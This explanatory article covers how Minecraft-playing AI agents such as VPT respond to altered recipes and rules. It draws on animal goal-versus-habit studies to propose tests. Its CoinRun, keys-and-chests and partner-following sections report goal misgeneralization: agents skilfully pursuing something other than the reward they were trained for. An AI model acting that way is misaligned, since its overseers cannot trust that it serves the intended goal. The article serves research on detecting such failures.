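# How Minecraft agents respond to altered recipes, biomes and game rules

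## What are Minecraft agents trained to do, and which parts of the game can be changed?

Minecraft agents are AI systems that play the video game Minecraft. Most see the same picture as a human player and press the same keys. Researchers train them because the game has long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, and because players have put a huge amount of recorded play online that a system can learn from. Trained agents are also convenient to experiment on, because an experimenter can change one rule, texture or starting position and leave the rest of the game alone. A deliberate change of this kind is called a perturbation, and it can help show whether an agent still works towards the outcome that its training rewarded or only repeats the steps that used to lead there.

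Mojang Studios released the full version of Minecraft in 2011 and has sold more than 425 million copies. The game's world is made of cubes of dirt, stone, wood, ore, water and lava, which players break, carry and place elsewhere. The game generates a new landscape for every world and fills it with biomes, which are regions such as forest, desert or ocean that have their own resources. It sets no compulsory objective. In survival mode, a player starts with nothing, has to eat, and meets monsters at night and in dark places. A player who dies drops everything and reappears near the starting point. Players progress mostly by crafting, which means arranging items in a small grid according to fixed recipes to make a new item.

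### From a log to a diamond

The recipes form a technology tree, a graph of the items and tools a player needs in order to obtain others. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) counted 371 items in the tree. Researchers have concentrated on the branch that leads to diamonds because it is long and allows few shortcuts.

| Item | What it takes | Where or with what |
|---|---|---|
| 4 planks | 1 log | the player's own 2×2 grid |
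| 4 sticks | 2 planks | the player's own 2×2 grid |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | the player's own 2×2 grid |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Cobblestone | a block of stone | wooden pickaxe or better |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| Iron ore | a block of ore | stone pickaxe or better |
| Iron ingot | 1 iron ore and some fuel | furnace |
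| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Diamond | a block of diamond ore | iron pickaxe or better |
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 diamonds, 2 sticks | crafting table |

According to player guides such as wikiHow's *Make a Pickaxe on Minecraft*, every pickaxe is made by placing three pieces of the chosen material across the top row and two sticks below the middle piece. A player who wastes nothing and burns coal in the furnace needs three logs, eleven cobblestones and three iron ores to mine the first diamond. This leaves two sticks, enough for the handle of a diamond pickaxe.

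Making a diamond pickaxe is slow for people too. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI project, timed paid players who knew the game. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, but a diamond pickaxe usually took more than 20 minutes. Within ten minutes, 57% of attempts produced an iron pickaxe and 12% produced a diamond pickaxe.

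### What the agent sees, does and gets paid for

Minecraft runs at 20 ticks per second, and an agent using the full human interface chooses an action at every tick. Baker and colleagues trained an agent that receives only the screen image, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they could still make out the crafting menus. At each tick, the agent chooses which of 20 keys and buttons to press and how to move the mouse. To craft, it has to open a menu and drag items into the right squares, or click through the game's recipe book. Even simple tasks can take many actions. Breaking one log takes about 60 consecutive ticks of attacking, so an agent that pressed the attack button at random would have about a 1 in 2<sup>60</sup> chance of succeeding.

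MineRL turned Minecraft into a standard training environment. A program repeatedly sends an action to the game and gets back the next picture and sometimes a reward. Each attempt, or episode, starts in a newly generated world. Guss, Houghton and colleagues also recorded more than 500 hours of human play on their own server, with the player's view, inventory and key presses at each tick, across tasks that run from chopping trees to obtaining a diamond. Later versions of the environment differ in ways that matter for experiments. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 MineRL competition, in which the agent received a list of its inventory along with the picture and could craft an item with a single command. Changing a recipe would change only what that agent must gather first, not the command. An agent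 that drags items by mouse might also have to learn a new layout.

The rewards also differ. The original MineRL diamond task gives one point for the diamond and nothing for the steps before it. The 2020 competition rewarded each milestone once per episode, from 1 point for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. Baker and colleagues rewarded every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe up to a quota. Eight logs are worth 1 point in total, three iron ores are worth 4, and each diamond pickaxe is worth 8 without limit. Under the last two schemes, crafting a wooden pickaxe is still rewarded when the agent already has an iron one and doesn't need it, which makes it harder to say what the agent's goal is.

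In all these tasks, the terrain changes with every episode, but the recipes, the look of the blocks and the physics normally stay the same. An agent may therefore train in a vast number of landscapes but under only one set of rules.

### Policies, controllers and planners

A policy is the trained function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. VPT is the best-known policy that goes straight from pixels to keyboard and mouse. Baker and colleagues first trained a helper network on about 2,000 hours of labelled play to work out which keys a player had pressed in a video. The helper then labelled about 70,000 hours of online footage, and the policy learned to predict the next human action from the frames so far. Finally, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning with the rewards described above, and it made a diamond pickaxe in some of its ten-minute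 episodes. During this stage, a penalty that weakened over time kept the policy close to its imitation of human players. Without the penalty, the agent lost skills before it could use them to earn rewards.

The Dreamer agents learn the same kind of policy in a different way. They train a world model, a network that predicts what will follow an action, and improve by practising inside its predictions. DreamerV3 reached diamonds without any human examples, though with simplified controls. Game-TARS is probably the strongest pixel-to-keyboard agent of 2025 with a published comparison. ByteDance Seed (2025, *Game-TARS*) trained it on many games and other computer tasks. On more than 800 short Minecraft tasks, it succeeded in 72% of those that involve moving about and handling objects, 55% of those in crafting menus and 66% of fights, compared with 6%, 1% and 4% for VPT. The comparison somewhat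 favours Game-TARS, because each task came as a written instruction and VPT cannot take instructions. The tasks could also be finished within 600 steps, so the scores do not show how well Game-TARS would do on the whole chain to a diamond.

Controllers can follow instructions, but only for short tasks. STEVE-1 extends VPT to follow text instructions, such as a request to chop a tree. According to *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), it can carry out only tasks that take several seconds. GROOT (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes a video clip as its instruction. One network compresses the clip into a compact description of what the player was doing, and another acts on that description in a different world. Human judges preferred GROOT to the best version of STEVE-1 about 70% of the time over 30 tasks, although STEVE-1 was better at crafting.

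By 2025 the distinction between policies and controllers had become less clear. Game-TARS follows written instructions, and it also scores higher than the controllers on the Minecraft tasks measured; STEVE-1 got 8%, 3% and 4% on the same three groups of tasks. For *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) at Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model on gameplay from other 3D games but not Minecraft, then tested it on 50 Minecraft tasks. The underlying language model was presumably trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so although the controls and scenery are new to the agent, the recipes may well not be.

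In a two-part agent, a language model acts as the planner, choosing subgoals ("get three iron ingots") that a controller or a set of scripted actions carries out. Voyager, from 2023, is the usual reference point. Its language model wrote short programs that call ready-made game functions, and it saved the ones that worked in a library for later use. Several successors replaced the scripts with a learned controller such as STEVE-1. It is hard to name a current leader because the systems differ in their controllers and in how much of the technology tree their designers give them at the start. The closest thing to a comparable figure is the score of OpenHA, a hierarchical agent from 2025, which was between 30% and 33% in all three groups of the Game-TARS comparison, though those tasks were short and needed very little planning.

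### What an experimenter can change

Recipes are the most obvious part of the game to change. Modified servers already restrict or replace what players can craft, and Guss, Houghton and colleagues suggested studies in which items swap functions. A simple change would make the iron pickaxe require five ingots instead of three, or gold instead of iron.

Experimenters can change how the game looks without changing its rules, for example by giving stone the texture of sand or dimming the light. They can also change the starting conditions while the blocks look and behave normally. The agent might begin in a desert with no tree in sight, or with tools it would usually have to make.

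Physics and survival rules can be changed so that hunger drains faster, a fall does more damage, or an ore yields two pieces instead of one. Minecraft also has a built-in setting that lets players keep their belongings when they die, which removes a penalty that every agent faces under the default rules.

Changes to actions and timing alter what the agent's output does. For example, the key for "forward" might move the character back, or a log might take 120 ticks to break instead of 60. Delay between observing and acting also belongs in this group. The VPT environment waits for the agent to act, so a slow network is not at a disadvantage there, but it would be in a game that ran in real time.

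### Three conditions for a test

The same change can answer quite different questions, depending on what may change inside the agent.

With a frozen policy, the experimenter puts the agent into the altered game without updating its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Jucys and colleagues tested VPT this way, changing what was in front of it and what it carried at the start. This shows what the agent learned in earlier training. A frozen policy can still react to events because its input includes the recent past, but VPT's memory covers only a few seconds, so it can hold little of what went wrong a minute ago.

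In adaptation without retraining, the weights also stay fixed, but the agent can store new information in a long text context, a library of programs, or a list of recipes that it can correct after a failed attempt. A planner that removes a wrong recipe from its list has adapted in this sense. This doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because the designers may have written the correction rule.

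Retraining starts the learning algorithm again in the changed game. The clearest case is the second round of the 2020 MineRL competition, where the organisers remapped textures, randomised the effects of actions and changed the game's dynamics. They then ran each team's training code from scratch, with a limit of 8 million frames and four days on one graphics processor. Retraining suited their aim well, which was to penalise methods that relied on hand-written knowledge of Minecraft. But it provides very little evidence of how an agent trained in the normal game would behave when the rules first changed, since no such agent takes part. Good scores after retraining and good scores with a frozen policy are both easy to report as "robust to changed dynamics", but the first are evidence about the learning algorithm and the second about the trained agent.

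### Crafter and MC-TextWorld

Full Minecraft is slow and takes a lot of compute to run, so some experimenters use substitutes. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements that range from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. It has hunger, thirst, sleep, enemies and a short technology tree, but leaves out nearly all of Minecraft's items. The agent sees a small patch of a grid from above and makes a tool with a single action beside a table, without a mouse, crafting menus or a separate smelting step. Crafter's rules are easy to alter and thousands of episodes take little compute, but a policy that does well there has not had to use a menu or find iron underground.

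MC-TextWorld is simpler still. The agent reads its inventory as text and names an action, such as mining, crafting or smelting an item, and the simulator checks whether the requirements are met. The simulator has no images, terrain, movement, enemies or controller errors, so it can test in isolation whether a planner detects a changed recipe. In the full game, the same planner could work out the new recipe and still fail because its controller never found the ore.

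## How could a changed rule tell a goal from a habit?

Suppose two agents play Minecraft under its normal rules. One is pursuing a diamond and makes a wooden pickaxe because it needs to mine stone. The other has learned to put three planks across the top row and two sticks below whenever it stands at a crafting table with those materials. Both make the pickaxe with the same mouse movements, go on to stone and iron, and earn the same reward. Watching more ordinary play wouldn't tell them apart, because the second agent's learned responses are the ones that lead to a diamond under the normal rules.

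A habit in Minecraft would be a long chain of responses, each triggered by what the agent sees and holds. It has to be more than a memorised string of key presses, because every episode starts in a new landscape and an agent that replayed fixed keys would miss the first tree. Such a chain works on new terrain as long as the rules stay the same. To tell it from goal pursuit, an experimenter has to change a rule so that the familiar response no longer produces its usual outcome, then see whether the agent keeps responding the same way or pursues the outcome by other means.

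### Rats, levers and spoiled food

Psychologists had the same problem telling goals from habits in rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might press because it expects the food, or because past rewards have made the sight of the lever trigger pressing. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. When both groups returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less. A general loss of appetite cannot explain this, because the control rats had a comparably strong aversion.

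This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it declines when its outcome loses value, and habitual if it continues regardless. This usage goes back to Dickinson's work, including his 1985 article on actions and habits. Experimenters withhold the food during the test because a rat that still received it could learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and then even a habit would fade.

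Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, gave the distinction a mathematical form. They define the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s as the probability that it eventually leads to reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, the sum runs over every situation that could follow, and "max" picks the best next action a′. In a final situation, the value is the reward, R(s).

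A model-based system stores T and R and works out values when it needs them by searching the tree of possible consequences. If the food is spoiled, R falls, and so does the value of pressing the lever. A model-free system stores only the finished Q values, with no record of which outcomes they came from, so its value for pressing stays high until the animal presses again and experiences the new result.

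Rats behave in both ways. After moderate training they press less for a devalued food, but after extensive training on one lever and one food they keep pressing. Extensive training does not have this effect when rats can choose between two actions that lead to different foods. Actions close to the reward, such as putting the head into the food tray, also seem to stay sensitive to devaluation for longer, though Daw and colleagues call this evidence less persuasive. To explain these results, they propose that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Tree search makes better use of scarce experience but adds errors at every step. Stored values need a lot of practice but then take almost no computation to use.

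A Minecraft policy that has practised for a very long time under one set of recipes resembles the overtrained rat. But its task is far more complex than pressing one lever, and rats trained on more complex tasks stayed flexible. The term "model-based" can also mislead in this comparison, because Dreamer agents use their learned model only for practice during training. In play, their policy network picks each action directly, without searching ahead.

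The other classic test, contingency degradation, changes the link between action and outcome but keeps the outcome's value the same. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, an animal learns to press a lever for food, then starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses, and it presses less if its behavior is goal-directed.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, ran a harsher version with people. They defined contingency as the probability of a reward after a response minus the probability without a response. This was 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 in training and 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 in the test, so participants earned more in the test by doing nothing. One cue had 24 two-minute blocks of training and another had 6. In the first experiment, the 50 participants analysed cut their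 response rate from about 0.9 to 0.38 for the heavily trained cue and to 0.36 for the other. The extra training had no detectable effect, so the test gave no evidence that it had produced a habit.

Participants in that research differed widely in whether they noticed the new contingency at all. This matters for testing artificial agents because a subject that hasn't noticed a change will look habitual. In rats, certain brain lesions remove sensitivity to contingency degradation but leave sensitivity to devaluation intact, so an artificial agent could also pass one of these tests and fail the other.

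### What carries over to a frozen policy

A new crafting recipe changes T but not R. The old arrangement of items no longer produces a pickaxe, while a diamond is still worth as much. A recipe change is therefore a form of contingency degradation, but a more demanding one, because the agent has to stop using the old recipe and find the new one, whereas the rat only has to press the lever less.

Devaluation is hard to run on a frozen policy such as VPT, which receives no reward at test time. Reward adjusted VPT's weights during training but was never part of its input, so if an experimenter set the reward for diamonds to zero, the agent could not detect the change. Training it further with the new reward would alter its behaviour, but the adaptation would then come from the training process.

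Animal researchers can lower the value of a reward by letting the animal eat its fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing. Mice with limited training then pressed less for it than after filling up on another flavour. VPT has no equivalent of satiety for diamonds. Its reward scheme has quotas that stop rewarding logs after the eighth, but the agent trained with those quotas, so stopping at eight logs would show only what it had already learned. Telling an agent that takes instructions to seek gold instead replaces its task, so it doesn't test whether an old response survives when its outcome loses value.

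### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), an AI safety paper, defines agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects, which is close to the logic of these tests. A firm would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

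Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays put but it knows the ice has become so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side. That second change alters what the mouse's actions do, much as a new recipe alters what placing planks does.

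The test requires that the mouse know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system selects its policy, which it can adapt to, from changes made afterwards, which it cannot. Most agents trained by reinforcement learning select their policy during training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process counts as an agent but that the trained policy in general does not, because it is frozen and would act differently only if someone retrained it in a different environment. They apply the same reasoning to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat.

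Adaptation in this definition usually means retraining when the system is a reinforcement-learning policy, but the definition doesn't require it. People can adapt after hearing a sentence, and a planner can adapt by correcting its list of recipes while its weights stay fixed. A frozen policy that reads a changed recipe off the screen and gathers the new ingredients is harder to classify. Its policy has not changed, since the same weights map a new picture to new actions, but its behavior in the game has adapted to a change in consequences, which is what the tests on rats measure. An experimenter who uses the definition has to say whether a change in behavior is enough or the policy itself must change. Otherwise a frozen policy fails by definition, whatever it does in the game.

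### CoinRun and the competent pursuit of the wrong thing

An agent can also flexibly and skilfully pursue something other than what its training rewarded, which is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

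"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as the two Minecraft agents do in the ordinary game. Moving the coin distinguished between them, but the agent might still have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, so "go right" fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The critic, a part of the trained system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, which means it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chose the agent's actions.

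Raw success rates can hide this kind of failure, because an agent that runs through a level will often touch a coin on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to Minecraft's technology tree. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent detoured to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Minecraft agents often earn reward for each tool on the way to a diamond, which gives them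 even more reason to pursue the tools for their own sake.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system can still achieve the intended goal in the new situation and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learns to follow an expert partner that knows the order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which shows a loss of capability but very little about its goals. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly.

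That second change is almost a contingency test, because following the partner used to bring reward and now brought punishment, and the agent could see its past reward in its input. A psychologist might call the following a habit, while Shah and colleagues describe it as the goal of imitating the partner. The agent adjusted its movements to get round obstacles and stay with the partner, which favours their description. But goal and habit are not the only possible answers, since behaviour may be flexible at one level, such as how to keep up with the partner, and rigid at another, such as whether to follow it.

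### A pickaxe made of dirt

Suppose an experimenter changes one recipe so that a wooden pickaxe takes three blocks of dirt and two sticks, and the recipe book shows the change. The new recipe is easy to follow because dirt is plentiful and a player can dig it by hand. A frozen policy chops a tree, makes planks, sticks and a crafting table as usual, and puts three planks across the top row, but gets no pickaxe. An agent acting from habit will probably try the planks again or move on as if it had the pickaxe. An agent whose goal is to get the pickaxe should look for another way to make it, then dig up some dirt and use that.

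Suppose, for illustration, that an agent pursuing a goal adapts to a changed rule with probability 0.6 and a habitual agent does so with probability 0.05. The 0.6 allows for goal-pursuing agents that fail for unrelated reasons, and the 0.05 for habitual agents that succeed by chance. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the agent pursues a goal by 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, and a failure multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.95, or about 0.42.

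Someone who starts at even odds would end up at about 92% after a success and 30% after a failure. A sceptic who starts at 10% would go to 57% or 4%. Success is strong evidence under these assumptions and failure is fairly weak, because a goal-pursuer fails 40% of the time anyway. The result depends heavily on the assumed chances:

| Chance that a goal-pursuer adapts | Chance that a habitual agent adapts | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by |
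|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.57 |

Running more episodes with the same frozen policy doesn't produce independent failures, because whatever stopped it the first time, such as an inability to read the recipe, will probably stop it again. Ten such failures therefore cut the odds by less than ten independent failures at 0.42 each, which would cut them by a factor of several thousand.

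The recipe book can also make a habit look like a goal. In the normal game, clicking on a recipe moves the ingredients into the grid if the player has them. An agent that habitually clicks on the picture of a pickaxe would get a dirt pickaxe without adjusting to the new rule, provided it had already picked up some dirt, as players often do. This would raise a habitual agent's chance of success well above 0.05. The experimenter would have to make sure that the agent has no dirt when it reaches the table and check whether it then goes to get some.

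Even a real success would show only that the agent is flexible about how it gets a pickaxe. Like the agent that was quite good at getting keys, it may have no goal beyond getting the item.

### Is this the cleanest test?

A rule change can help tell a goal from a habit because the two predict different behaviour under the new rule, while the landscape, the controls and the look of the blocks stay the same. Recordings of ordinary play don't offer this comparison. A rule change is not clearly the cleanest method available, though, because both failure and success can have other explanations.

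An agent may fail because it can't see the recipe clearly. VPT sees a shrunken version of the screen, in which the dirt icon is only a few pixels wide and brownish, like the planks icon. Perception errors can also look like habit, as when VPT attacks a villager it has apparently mistaken for a tree. An agent that can barely make out the recipe belongs in the table's 0.2 row, where failure provides almost no evidence.

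An agent may also fail because it lacks information. If it never opens the recipe book, it has no particular reason to try dirt. Psychologists meet the same problem when a devaluation doesn't work properly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that deficient devaluation leads researchers to classify goal-directed actions as habits. A rat that still likes the food has good reason to keep pressing the lever. VPT also has a short memory, so it may have lost the evidence that planks no longer work by the time it has walked away from the table.

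Lack of skill is another possible explanation. The agent may have hardly ever put dirt into a crafting grid, because there was almost no reason to in the normal game.

Experimenters can reduce these problems with controls. One is a matched cosmetic change, in which the recipe still takes planks but the planks or their icons look about as different from normal as dirt would. If an agent copes with this change but fails when the recipe takes dirt, unfamiliar images probably didn't cause the failure. Adams and Dickinson used the same reasoning when they gave their control rats an aversion to the other food. Experimenters can also display the new rule prominently and check separately that the agent can dig dirt and place it in a grid. Good controls help mostly by making failures more informative. If they raise a goal-pursuer's chance of adapting from 0.6 to 0.9, a failure multiplies the odds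 that the agent is pursuing a goal by 0.11 instead of 0.42.

The replies have limits. Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether two changes are equally strange to a neural network, and a difference that looks small to a person may be large for the network. Displaying the recipe helps only an agent that has learned to read recipes, and VPT may have learned from its human examples to click on the pickaxe without looking at the ingredients. A language-model planner, by contrast, can be told too much. The message "pickaxes now take dirt" leaves the planner to work out what to do, but "collect three dirt" turns the experiment into a test of following instructions.

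Success on a changed-rule test is ambiguous if the agent's training was varied. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world to collect apples, with shields to protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not, and behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full test length of 200 steps. Likewise, a Minecraft agent trained with a different pickaxe recipe in every episode could learn to use whatever the book displays, and would pass the dirt test easily.

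An agent that trained on varied recipes and adapts to a new one may have a goal or a more elaborate habit, depending on the definition. If goal-directed behaviour means behaviour that changes with its consequences and still serves the outcome, the agent has it, at least for recipes. If the term is reserved for systems that work out consequences in the way Daw and colleagues' tree search does, we would need to know how the network produces the behaviour, which we cannot learn from the test. For predicting what the agent will do next, the range of changes it can handle seems more useful than the label. An agent that trained on varied recipes may still fail when pickaxes start to break after a single use. Success across many unrelated changes would be harder to explain as rehearsal, and a theorem discussed later connects such broad robustness with a learned causal model. Anyone interpreting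 a success needs to know, at a minimum, what variation the agent met in training.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness. The most useful measure for the dirt pickaxe comes from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), because it separates goal pursuit from skill. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities, on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

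As a Minecraft example with invented numbers, suppose an agent can dig dirt on request in 90% of attempts and arrange items in the grid in 80%. If it used those skills fully, it would make a dirt pickaxe about 72% of the time. If it succeeds in 36% of episodes and a random agent never does, its score is 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5. The method assumes the agent can be given a task, so it could suit Game-TARS or a language-model planner but not VPT, which cannot be told to dig dirt.

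Langosco and colleagues used a different approach, taken from earlier work by Orseau and others. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing one of a set of possible rewards, and if it were a "device", a fixed rule that pursues no reward. In a small grid world, this method put the probability of a goal-pursuing agent at 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the wrong place and at 0.067 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. It therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a breakdown, which a success rate cannot do. But it needs a list of possible rewards and soon becomes impossible to compute in larger environments, so it is far from usable in Minecraft. Kenton and colleagues also object that this kind of measure considers only what a system actually does, so it may class a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident.

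*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a related measure from 2024, which scores goal-directedness by how well an assumed utility function predicts behaviour. It also explains that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and a pixel-based Minecraft policy doesn't generalise perfectly either. The researchers therefore also probe the network's internal representations for information about its goal. Probing a Minecraft policy in the same way would complement a recipe test, since the policy could carry information about the diamond internally and still fail to use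 it.

The Functional Intentionality Test, proposed by Chiappetta and Mahari in 2026 and summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), rates a system's purpose partly by how stable its goal remains under ambiguity and how well it resists redirection. Its lowest level is purely reactive behaviour. These two criteria would not separate the two Minecraft agents, because habits are persistent too. An agent that keeps putting planks in the grid out of habit is also very hard to redirect. To tell a goal from a habit, a test has to change which means work and check whether the agent finds another way to reach the same outcome.

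*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Behavioural methods have to assume what a goal is before they can detect one, and with methods that look inside the network, it is hard to establish what counts as one. This is a strong objection to any single score meant to measure how goal-directed Minecraft agents are. It is a much weaker objection to the experiment itself, because an observer doesn't need to settle what a goal is to record whether an agent goes off to dig for dirt when its planks stop working.

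## What does the VPT agent do when its usual steps or surroundings are disturbed?

Jucys and colleagues tested VPT, with its weights fixed, in situations it had rarely or never met in training. They gave it items it would normally have to gather, rearranged its inventory, blanked out its view, wiped its memory, and put a villager where a tree trunk should be. Minecraft's rules stayed the same throughout, so these experiments can't answer questions that changing a recipe might. But several of them break the usual link between one step and the next, and an agent that only repeats learned responses should handle that worse than one working towards an outcome.

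### What VPT does in an ordinary episode

Baker and colleagues trained the agent in three rounds, and most of its progress through the technology tree came from the last one.

| Model | Training | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Imitation of about 70,000 hours of online video | 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for paid players, and no wooden tools |
| Early-game model | More imitation, on videos of players starting a new world | 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but no new skills |
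| Final agent | Reinforcement learning over about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes | An iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, a diamond in almost 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Jucys and colleagues report nearly the same results for the final agent, which gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes, diamonds in 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2%. They also describe its behaviour as very consistent. It goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs, and then crafts and mines through the remaining steps. When it makes a diamond pickaxe, it takes three to ten minutes.

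VPT made a diamond pickaxe in only about one in eight of the attempts in which it found a diamond. Paid players did so about four times in five, finding a diamond in 15% of ten-minute attempts and making the pickaxe in 12%. VPT may usually have found fewer than the three diamonds it needed, or run out of time, or had too few successes in training to learn the step well. An agent that had simply learned to seek diamonds could produce the same figures, so they don't show which outcome, if any, VPT is pursuing.

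### A long task with a six-second memory

VPT's memory covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. Jucys and colleagues compare it to Clive Wearing, a musician who could still play long piano pieces after amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory. If anything, the comparison supports the idea that VPT acts from habit, since each phrase of a well-practised piece can prompt the next without the player having the whole piece in mind.

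The agent can see some of its progress on the screen. The hotbar, a row of nine slots along the bottom, shows some of what it is carrying. If there is a stone pickaxe but no iron pickaxe, the next step is probably to find iron ore. VPT may also use a few older frames. It is a transformer, a type of network that uses weights, called attention, to set how much each remembered frame contributes to the current decision. Jucys and colleagues found that VPT always gives weight to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier ones, such as those showing a cobblestone block breaking or the pop-up after making a stone pickaxe. They think these frames help the agent recognise which part of the task it has reached, but they call the examples speculative.

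The agent coped well when the researchers put items in different hotbar slots, or in parts of the inventory that are visible only with the menu open. They describe it as "quite robust" to this but don't give a success rate. This makes it unlikely that VPT's actions depend on one exact arrangement of the screen. It is only weak evidence that the agent has a goal, because the people in VPT's training videos presumably kept their items in many different places, so the agent may have had plenty of practice at finding a log wherever it was.

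Removing the memory did far more damage. Jucys and colleagues reset the network at every tick so that it saw only the current frame. VPT barely reached a tree, slowly chopped a single log and never crafted anything. It lost skill, like the agent in the earlier experiment that got stuck when its view was turned upside down, so we can learn very little from this about what VPT was trying to do.

In a milder version, Jucys and colleagues replaced 128 consecutive frames with plain red, starting at frame 150, which pushed everything else out of the agent's memory. The agent had been standing at a tree, and within a few frames of the normal picture returning, the probability that it would attack was back to nearly 100%. The probabilities for turning the camera took much longer to recover. Chopping a tree that is already in front of the agent apparently needs little more than the sight of the tree,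 as we would expect of a habit, but a person who glanced away and looked back would also carry on chopping. Jucys and colleagues note that the result may depend on when the red frames began.

The researchers also inserted a single frame of the open inventory at tick 50 of an otherwise normal sequence. One part of the network focused on that frame for most of the time it stayed in memory. The frame still affected the agent's choices more than 128 frames later, but only by around 0.1%. VPT therefore carries some information from more than 128 frames back, though probably too little to hold a plan.

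### Giving the agent a head start

Jucys and colleagues tested habit more directly by making a familiar step unnecessary. VPT normally begins by chopping four logs, so they gave it four logs at the start of an episode. An agent following a fixed order of steps would chop trees anyway, while an agent working toward a crafting table could make it immediately.

In most of a little over 500 episodes, VPT crafted with the logs in its inventory and went on with the task. In the first episode, however, it ran around for a bit, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went off to find trees. This looks like a striking case of habit, and the researchers wanted to film it, but it took over 500 more episodes to happen again. Two cases in that many episodes is a rate of about 0.4%, so seeing one on the first try was unlikely, and that episode alone would have given the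 wrong idea of what VPT usually does.

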